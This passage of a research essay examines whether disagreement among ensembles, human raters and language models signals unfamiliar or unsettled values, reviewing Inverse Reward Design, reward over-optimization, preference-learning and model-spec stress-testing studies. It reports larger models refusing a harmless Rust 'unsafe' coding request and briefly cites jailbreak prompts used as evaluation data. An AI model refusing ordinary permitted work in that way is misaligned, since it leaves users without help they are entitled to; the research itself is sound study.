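In a model like this, precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, simply adds up. The prior contributes 1 to the precision of w₁ and each observation contributes another 1, for a total of 100, so its variance falls to 0.01. The observations say nothing about w₂, because f₂ was always 0, and its variance stays at 1. If each member of a large ensemble draws its weights from these updated distributions, the standard deviation of their scores is

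u(f) = √(0.01·f₁² + 1·f₂²)

The formula for disagreement is the ordinary distance from the origin, except that it shrinks lengths along feature 1 by a factor of ten. Disagreement is √(0.01 × 100) = 1 at (10, 0) and also 1 at (0, 1). Ten units along feature 1, which the training data covered, therefore cause as much disagreement as one unit along feature 2, which the data missed.

Applying the same formula to the difference between two outcomes gives the disagreement about how much better one is than the other. The outcomes (10, 0) and (9, 0) have spreads of 1 and 0.9, but the difference between their scores has a spread of only 0.1, which error bars on the individual outcomes don't show.

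Suppose we had started with a prior variance of 0.01 on w₂, because we thought feature 2 was unlikely to matter much. The spread at (0, 1) would fall from 1 to 0.1, so the outcome would look ten times as familiar, although we would have no more data about it. Measuring feature 2 in units ten times as large would have the same effect, because the outcome would become (0, 0.1), where the original prior variance of 1 gives a spread of 0.1. If we left feature 2 out of the description, the spread would be zero.

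Prior assumptions about which features matter determine what counts as unfamiliar. With fitted models, measuring disagreement therefore still requires choosing in advance which features of the world are important, though avoiding that choice was part of its appeal. An ensemble of neural networks has no explicit prior variances, but its architecture, starting weights and earlier training play the same role, and members that share them may extrapolate alike.

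More data removes the prior's influence only in the directions that the data cover. If N observations cover all directions, the spread approaches a Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin, divided by √N. Because of this division, disagreement about an outcome can fade even if the outcome stays as strange as ever. Li and colleagues observed something similar with a model that classified images as airplanes, dogs or trucks and tracked the uncertainty in its weights. As the model trained on more data from those three classes, its uncertainty became less useful for detecting other kinds of image.

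Whether fading disagreement is a fault depends on what we want to detect. If the reward is linear, 99 observations at (1, 0) are good evidence about (10, 0), and more would be better. But none of those observations is near (10, 0). If the reward rises until (2, 0) and then collapses, every member of the ensemble will be wrong about (10, 0), and further observations at (1, 0) will only reduce their disagreement.

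### Inverse Reward Design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues used this effect to make a robot avoid things its designer hadn't thought of. The experiments are small and old by the field's standards, but they show each step of the reasoning.

An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps of dirt, grass and targets, where it works well. Later the robot encounters lava. If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight through, because Alice didn't include a penalty for lava.

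Inverse Reward Design treats what Alice wrote as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given function, the proxy, if the behavior that results in the training environment is good by her true standards:

P(proxy | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

The number β represents Alice's skill as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible set of true weights. An exact calculation would require working out the robot's behavior under every proxy that Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their methods uses a sample of proxies, and the other treats the robot's training behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

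The training maps contain no lava, so a reward function that heavily penalizes lava would have led to the same behavior there as one that rewards it. Alice's choice is no evidence for one over the other. As with feature 2 in the linear example, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot's planner draws a sample of weights from the posterior and looks for the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. Maximizing the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights.

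A worst case depends on where we put zero. If we shift the scale so that one option scores 0 under every set of weights, the robot will choose that option unless all the sampled weights favor another. This is Bewley's inertia rule, with the zero point as the status quo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points, and the average features of the robot's training behavior worked best. They think this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right zero point to vary with the situation.

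The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Failure was measured by the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava and learned to avoid it. In another, one sensor registered lava as grass and a second registered it as a target. The robot went to the place that both sensors identified as a target.

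In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava. Each type of terrain produced 50 noisy numbers, and Alice's reward came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar types, with targets worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. The robot still avoided lava, because some reward functions that fitted the training behavior gave lava's unusual numbers a very low value. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target, which removed the evidence of danger before the robot began to reason about rewards.

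Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Alice would not hesitate over either. Both belong with the cure for malaria in the table, because they are physically new but their value is undisputed. The possible reward functions disagree only because training contained no evidence about gold or lava. For evaluators like these, disagreement can't be an alternative to distance from past experience, because that distance causes it. Their disagreement also provides little evidence about whether human values are settled, which counts against premise 3 as well.

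If the problem is that a robot doesn't know what a person values, it can ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose owner would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. During training it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that her reward function ignores overnight flights. The program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals her preference about overnight flights, which the best flight in training could not reveal. In simulations with 20 questions, the method often recovered the true reward function completely.

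Cautious planners can perform poorly until their questions are answered. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) added new features to a robot's surroundings over time and found that cautious planners tended to stay near their starting point. Some ignored the goal altogether, a problem known as blindness to success. The planners' paths improved abruptly once answers to enough questions had removed most of the uncertainty.

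### Closer responses that caused more disagreement

In the linear example, moving away from the training data increases disagreement. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case where distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions. They trained three versions of a language model on human preferences with a method that holds the model near a reference policy. A coefficient, also called β, sets how tightly the method holds it, and the three versions used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further to raise its score from an ensemble of three reward models, using grade-school math problems so that they could check the answers.

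Tighter training produced responses closer to the reward models' training data, with the average distance falling from about 0.175 at the lowest β to about 0.163 at the highest. But the ensemble's mean disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, and the damage from over-optimization, by the paper's own index, rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and disagreement, but three settings are very little evidence. Three numbers can be ordered in only six ways, so chance alone would produce a steady rise one time in six. The last increase, from 2.03 to 2.09, is only 3%, and all the models came from one family.

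The proposed explanation is also weakly supported. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that tight training lowers the model's entropy, so it spreads its choices over fewer possible words, and that these narrower responses lead the reward models to disagree. But the entropies they measured were all between about 0.81 and 0.82. Their theory doesn't support the explanation either, because they state that entropy cannot rise as β increases, while the proof in their appendix concludes that it cannot fall.

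The distance and disagreement measurements may be based on different responses. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the second round of training, but the disagreement figures appear to have been collected during that round, while the models were changing.

The choice of cosine distance could also produce the pattern by itself. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of features and ignores their magnitudes. In the linear example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) point in the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is zero, but the ensemble's spread is 0.1 at the first and 1 at the second. If tighter training led to responses whose feature lists had larger magnitudes, disagreement could rise while cosine distance fell. A measure that took magnitude into account, such as the Mahalanobis distance, might then have risen along with the disagreement.

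## Disagreement among people

Premise 3 holds that values are unsettled wherever evaluators disagree. Disagreement among fitted models is little evidence for this, because they disagree about whatever their training data left out. People are a fairer test, since the values are theirs. But people disagree about how long a chatbot's answer should be as well as about who should get a kidney, and the two disagreements can produce the same disagreement score.

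### Scoring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. Chance alone can make it high. Two judges who each pick answer A 90% of the time without reading anything will agree on 82% of cases, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the agreement we observe and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance, then

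κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the table below, two pairs of judges each compare answers A and B to 100 prompts.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose B | 40 | 0 |
| They choose differently (10 each way) | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
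| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Both pairs agree on 80 prompts, but only the first pair agrees more often than chance would predict. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges.

When judges also rate how much better one answer is, a weighted kappa can account for the size of their disagreements. Quadratic weighting counts a two-step gap on the scale four times as heavily as a one-step gap. Kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance.

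Kappa describes a whole collection of cases, but an optimizer needs a figure for each comparison. That figure could be the chance that two randomly chosen judges differ. If a share p of people prefers A and the rest prefer B, this chance is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 18% for a 90–10 split and 50% for an even split. A small panel gives a poor estimate of it. When 90% of people prefer A, four random judges will all agree about 66% of the time, making the estimate 0 instead of 18%.

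### Why people disagree about chatbots' answers

Most preference datasets show only which answer won. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagreed, using individual judgments obtained for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair, either calling a tie or saying which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer on its own for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

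A pair of answers counted as diverging if people disagreed about which was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. On this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person significantly preferred one answer and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. Weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, so the average squared difference between two people's ratings was 73% of the level expected by chance in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a developer who used it would not have trained on them.

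To classify the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection, then had three team members label 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
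| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing was nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake mattered, or existed | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Refusing because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because of inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
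| Two refusals | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. The four causes related to style (length, format, taste and complexity) make up 51% of all labels in MultiPref and 67% in HelpSteer2. Including unclear prompts raises these shares to 63% and 80%.

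Refusals are the closest thing in the table to moral questions. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other said there were none. Refusals of all kinds account for 5% of the labels in HelpSteer2 but 28% in MultiPref. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection Anthropic made to study harmlessness, which may explain much of the difference. The samples are also small, so a share of 16% could easily be off by 7 points. The choice of cause is also partly a matter of opinion, since agreement among the three labelers, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

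Most of this disagreement is poor evidence of unsettled values. A person who wants 53 words about necklaces and a person who wants 356 can both have definite preferences, and a chatbot can satisfy both. If the prompt was unclear, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. If people disagree about an error, someone can look up the answer. Pooling everyone's value functions would still make the necklace comparison unsettled, so premise 3 holds if read literally. But an optimizer has no reason to be cautious about the length of gift advice.

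### Why one score per answer hides the split

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they rarely give two answers similar scores when people are divided over them. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. On new pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the diverging pairs where each answer had someone who significantly preferred it. Even when most people had called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

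Treating a small gap between a model's scores for two answers as a sign of disagreement was slightly worse than guessing. AUROC, the usual measure of such a detector, is the probability that it ranks a random diverging pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice didn't help. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge named a winner about as often in diverging pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%). When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

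Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the model's input. It includes who the judge is, which aim the judge had in mind, and momentary slips. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US program for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are better off, and they rate an answer 5 without this information and 4 with it. The other 20% rate it 0 without the information and 10 with it. The average rating is higher with the information, 5.2 compared with 4. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a reward model trained on their comparisons will give that answer the higher score. The paper proves that no method can always recover the averages from comparisons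 alone, even with unlimited data.

With more than two options, ordinary training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The reason is a condition that the best-fitting scores must meet. For each option a, the wins that the model predicts must add up to the wins that people gave it:

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

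Both sums run over the other options c, and the result assumes that people compare every pair equally often. The left side rises with r(a), so an option with more wins on the right side must have a higher score. Suppose 60% of judges rank A above B and B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C and C above A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
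| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of judges prefer A to B. Without C, which no judge ranks first, A would have won. A's supporters could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would cut B's average to 40%. The scores therefore depend on which options were available and on how honestly judges reported their preferences.

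### Learning the spread as well as the score

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If an answer beats some strong rivals and loses to some weak ones, no single score fits its record well, and a larger σ improves the fit. A second, categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Unlike an ensemble's spread, this one is meant to capture differences among the judgments themselves.

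Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 up, its value was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. The average value keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda count drops by half at 0.8, from about 0.90 to 0.45, and the scores from ordinary training dropped with it. The distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8. Alexander's argument about extremes predicts this pattern, but here the experimenters had built it into the options' values.

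The next experiment used real comparisons from Anthropic. Half the judgments were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the model's training data didn't label which were which. Hidden context can be measured by the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, with a lower share indicating more hidden context. For the version of the model that predicts means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 when it was trained only on the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 when trained only on harmlessness and 0.53 when trained on both. The drop revealed the conflict between the two aims even without labels.

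The spread also helped in choosing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues took jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The models in the table below all learned from the combined data, and the last column shows how often they picked the more helpful of two answers to ordinary prompts.

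| How the model ranks answers | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked answers by mean score. The benefit came from ranking them by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. An answer that explains how to cut down a stop sign is helpful but harmful, so its predicted scores vary widely and their 1st percentile is low, while the scores for a polite refusal vary less.

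This experiment had two clear aims, but ordinary disagreement is messier. When Zhang and colleagues applied the mean-and-deviation method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it detected diverging pairs with an AUROC of only 0.55 and 0.57. It also predicted which answer people preferred much less accurately than ordinary models trained on the same data, with an accuracy of 53% and 57% compared with 65% to 68%.

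Zhang and colleagues then trained their model on ties and the strength of each preference, and allowed one judge's scores for two answers to be correlated. Someone who dislikes long answers will mark down both answers if both are long, so each answer's scores can vary widely even when judges agree on which is better. These changes restored the lost accuracy and raised detection to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The best detector, at 0.65 on HelpSteer2, predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and classified an answer as divisive if 1 and 5 were both likely. It would still rank an agreed pair as more disputed than a diverging one about a third of the time.

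Zhang and colleagues used the best detector to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. In 21 of them (42%), the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, which caused only 4% to 5% of the diverging pairs in the original collections. Another 8 prompts were unclear. The detector may rank prompts that draw refusals too high, because people tend to give a refusal either a very low score or a very high one. Still, a penalty that applied only to the most extreme disagreement would skip most disputes about length, and a larger share of the disagreements it covered would be about values.

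### Whether unfamiliar cases divide people more

All these prompts were everyday requests. If disagreement shows where outcomes stop being familiar, people should disagree more about strange cases, or at least give less steady answers. The philosopher Edouard Machery makes a similar argument in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He thinks people's judgments about philosophers' thought experiments are unreliable because the experiments tend to describe unusual situations and separate features that normally go together.

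One such case is about a man whose brain, unknown to him, always estimates the temperature correctly. He correctly believes that his room is 71 degrees, and people are asked whether he knows it. In an experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Wright, 55% said yes if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and 40% said yes after a clear case of knowledge. Later experiments with more participants reproduced this effect only in part. Despite the effect in her experiment, Wright (2010) concludes in *On intuitional stability* that judgments about concrete cases are often stable and that people can partly tell which of their own judgments are. If so, asking judges how sure they are could be a simple way to find the unstable answers.

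*Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews evidence that different groups of people give much the same answers even to strange cases. In one international study, people read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and 47% said that someone there could have free will, with no significant difference between world regions. When researchers tested 14 thought experiments that others had suspected men and women would answer differently, only one showed a difference. People disagree about these cases, but their answers divide in much the same way across groups.

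The wording of a question can matter more than where people live. In an experiment that Knobe describes, most people said that nobody could be fully morally responsible for anything in a universe where every event is completely caused by earlier events. When the question was instead about a man in that universe who killed his wife and children, most people said he was fully responsible. Judges who saw only one version would mostly agree with one another, and their agreement would hide the conflict between the answers to the two versions.

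Familiar questions can be just as divisive. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, three of the repeated choices had an obvious answer. In those choices, at least 99% of responses favored the same patient, and individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time.

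The other three choices were hard, though not unusual. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had an elderly dependent, was underweight and would be able to work 20 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no elderly dependents, was obese and would be able to work 40 hours. Responses split 53 to 47. The other two hard choices split 63 to 37 and 72 to 28. On all three, individuals gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time.

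These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from people who waver. On the most evenly split choice, two answers would match about half the time if they came from different people and roughly three-quarters of the time if they came from the same person. Most people therefore had fairly steady views that conflicted with those of others.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight features favored one patient, and less so when the features were evenly balanced. Some people seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to answer partly at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system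 should follow people who change their minds after reflection but ignore slips caused by tiredness. However, a record of choices alone doesn't show whether a change came from reflection or tiredness.

People's judgments about artificial dilemmas are not obviously less stable than their judgments about general moral statements. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about causing one person's death to save five others, twice, about a week apart. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The share that switched sides ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a transplant to 20% for one about gas, although both are artificial. The correlation between first and second ratings across the six dilemmas was 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.82 in earlier studies that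 asked people twice about general moral statements.

People also waver on choices that aren't moral. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects repeated a choice between risky options that they found almost equally attractive, and made the same choice only 70.8% of the time. People may also form their preferences as they choose. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* reports that people's choices between patients often conflicted with policies they endorsed later in the same experiment. It proposes that people had no policy in mind when they chose, and formed a preference from the patients they were comparing.

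In these studies, disagreement and wavering seem to depend on how evenly the considerations balance, and much less on how strange the case is. This reading is tentative because none of the studies varied the two separately. If it is right, a disagreement measure is better at finding hard comparisons than unfamiliar ones. It would flag an everyday choice between two kidney patients, but not a bizarre outcome that every consideration favored. That suits an optimizer that only has to separate settled comparisons from unsettled ones.

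However, people may waver because two options are almost equally good by a single standard, rather than because the comparison between standards is unsettled. The small-improvement argument suggests a way to tell these cases apart. If one more year of life for the first patient were enough to produce agreement, the options were nearly tied, but if people remained divided after several such improvements, the comparison would look unsettled.

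### Who the judges are

In the college chatbot example, the measured disagreement depends on who the judges are. With 80% of users from better-off families, two random users have a 32% chance of disagreeing about the Pell Grant. In a panel with equal numbers from each group the chance is 50%, and in a panel of only better-off students it is zero. Recruiting more better-off students would make the estimate more precise but would still leave out the other group's views. HelpSteer2's judges all worked in the United States, and both collections used only fluent English speakers, so neither can show how people elsewhere would disagree.

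Sometimes the majority verdict depends on the panel but the amount of disagreement doesn't. Philosophers have long discussed a story in which Kurt Gödel stole his theorem from a man called Schmidt. The question is whether a speaker who knows only that "Gödel" proved the theorem is referring to the thief or to Schmidt when using the name. Across studies of this and similar stories, Knobe reports that 56% of answers from Western participants favored the thief or his counterpart, compared with 45% from Asian participants. The majority answer differs, but the chance that two members of the same group disagree is about 49% in both. Philosophers largely agree that the name refers to the thief, so a panel of philosophers would have made the question look settled even though ordinary speakers in both regions are almost evenly split.

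Researchers dispute how far such results generalize. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call an earlier version of Knobe's account "seriously mistaken" and say it misrepresents the research. Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*. He accepts that the studies they cite found significant differences between groups, but argues that the overall patterns in those studies are remarkably similar.

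Both sides accept that personality and style of thinking matter for some questions. People who do well on tests of reflective thinking are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and people with more empathic concern are more strongly drawn to rules against doing so. A developer who screened judges for careful reasoning could therefore shift the panel's moral verdicts without changing its mix of ages, sexes and nationalities. In practice, choosing a panel means deciding which value functions belong in U.

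## Disagreement among language models about written principles

Companies that train chatbots also write down how their models should behave, which is another way to decide which value functions belong in U. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public list of principles and examples in which higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Ideally, the text would rule out enough value functions for the rest to agree, and any two careful readers would approve of the same answers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases where the text falls short of this by finding requests that language models answer in very different ways.

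### From pairs of values to a disagreement score

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that forced a trade-off. In one request, which sets task adherence against business optimization, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The language models also rewrote each request twice, once leaning heavily toward each value. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, about 300,000 of which differed enough to draw different answers.

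Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Asking a model to score answers directly gave inconsistent results, so the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways of answering each request, from extremely opposed to the first value (0) to extremely in favor of it (6). It did the same for the second value. An automated step then matched each real answer to a position on both scales. Disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

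D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

Disagreement counts as high when D is at least 1.5. Twelve models split evenly between scores of 5 and 2 would just reach that threshold. If eleven models gave a score of 5 and one gave 0, D would be only about 1.4, so D can stay below the threshold even when one model disagrees sharply with the rest.

At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the 300,000 requests. That share is weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. But the requests are for familiar things, such as board presentations and short stories, rather than anything physically strange, so a distance measure probably wouldn't flag them. This supports premise 4, although nobody calculated the distances.

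### When all five models fail

The next step was to compare the disagreement with OpenAI's own rules. Three language models acted as judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read the entire April 2025 Model Spec and labeled answers from the five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

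| | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues reason that five very different answers cover many possible strategies, so at least one should be acceptable if the rules are clear. If all five fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five failed for 0.7% of the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed least, and for 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most.

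The table supports a weaker conclusion than the fivefold rise from 1.1% to 5.1% suggests, because requests with high disagreement produced more failures of every kind. Among requests where at least one answer failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time when OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Most of the rise therefore comes from individual failures becoming more common. The argument still partly holds, because more varied answers should have made it rarer for all five to fail together, but it did not become rarer.

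On 77% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models, the judges thought some answers followed the Model Spec and others broke it. Disagreement among the models was a much better sign that some model had broken a rule than that the rules didn't settle how to answer.

Models can also give very different answers that all comply with the written principles. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The Model Spec permitted both responses without ranking them, which could be an oversight or deliberate.

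### Judges who read the same rule differently

When three language models judged 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.42. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues treat these disagreements as a second way to find unclear principles. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate a rule about accuracy. A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate.

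Judges can also be inconsistent when the rules are clear. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changed models' verdicts. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of the changed verdicts could reasonably be explained by an ambiguous case or by new wording that was only nearly equivalent. Another 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases under wording certified as equivalent. The high end may be an overestimate because one type of rewording moved an exception to the front of the policy, where it could attract more attention. Without that type, the range was about 15% to 34%.

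Replacing the judge also changes compliance scores. Rhodes and Singer (2026) had two more judges rescore stored answers from *BMMS*, a system for testing models against any written policy. A single model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models stayed in the same order. The comparisons between columns in the table above are therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

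Different tests of the same model can give very different impressions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time. Rhodes and Singer found that it failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that applied to it. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday requests, while Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with four requests, one of which pressed the model to break it. Guo and Wolfe also gave their judge a short note on what compliance meant in each case. They think the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the judge, but the notes made the judging more accurate.

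### Gaps in the document and gaps in values

Models from four companies were trained differently, which affected their answers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, for example, while OpenAI's tended to favor efficiency. Some disagreements came from mistakes rather than from unsettled human values. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, several larger models refused, apparently mistaking a standard feature of the language for a security risk. The smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless.

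Comparing only OpenAI's models removes the differences between companies, but the five models still differ in size and age. Guo and Wolfe note that the Model Spec has changed since the older models were trained. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, add that outsiders don't know which version shaped which model. They argue that disagreement can be a misleading sign of contradictions in the document, since models can differ when it is consistent and can all resolve a contradiction the same way. For example, a search for disagreement would have missed a conflict between rules over a request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused to write it, but the judges marked every refusal as a failure because the Model Spec also includes an instruction to present perspectives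 from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

Xie and colleagues looked for contradictions in the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority, since a rule with higher authority already overrides one with lower authority. A language model then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a situation where two rules apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. It found 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the researchers dropped these requirements and just asked for inconsistencies, the model reported 221 candidates, of which three were real.

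In one confirmed conflict, a user asks for explanatory comments in code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code in return. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, but under another, code should normally run. In another conflict, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read. One rule forbids adding comments to such output, and another requires the model to point out false premises.

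These are gaps in the document, but they're hardly evidence of deep uncertainty about human values. OpenAI could close either one by stating which rule takes priority, and most users would probably accept whichever it chose. The document can also be clear where people disagree. In one Model Spec example, the model is supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Some people would object strongly to helping, and in terms of U, OpenAI has excluded their value functions. Models that all followed the example would agree with one another, but their agreement would not be evidence about whether those people are wrong.

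Disagreement among models is most useful for finding the parts of a document that someone should reread. The reader still has to work out whether the cause is a contradiction in the text, a badly trained model, or a question on which people's values conflict.

### How the question is put

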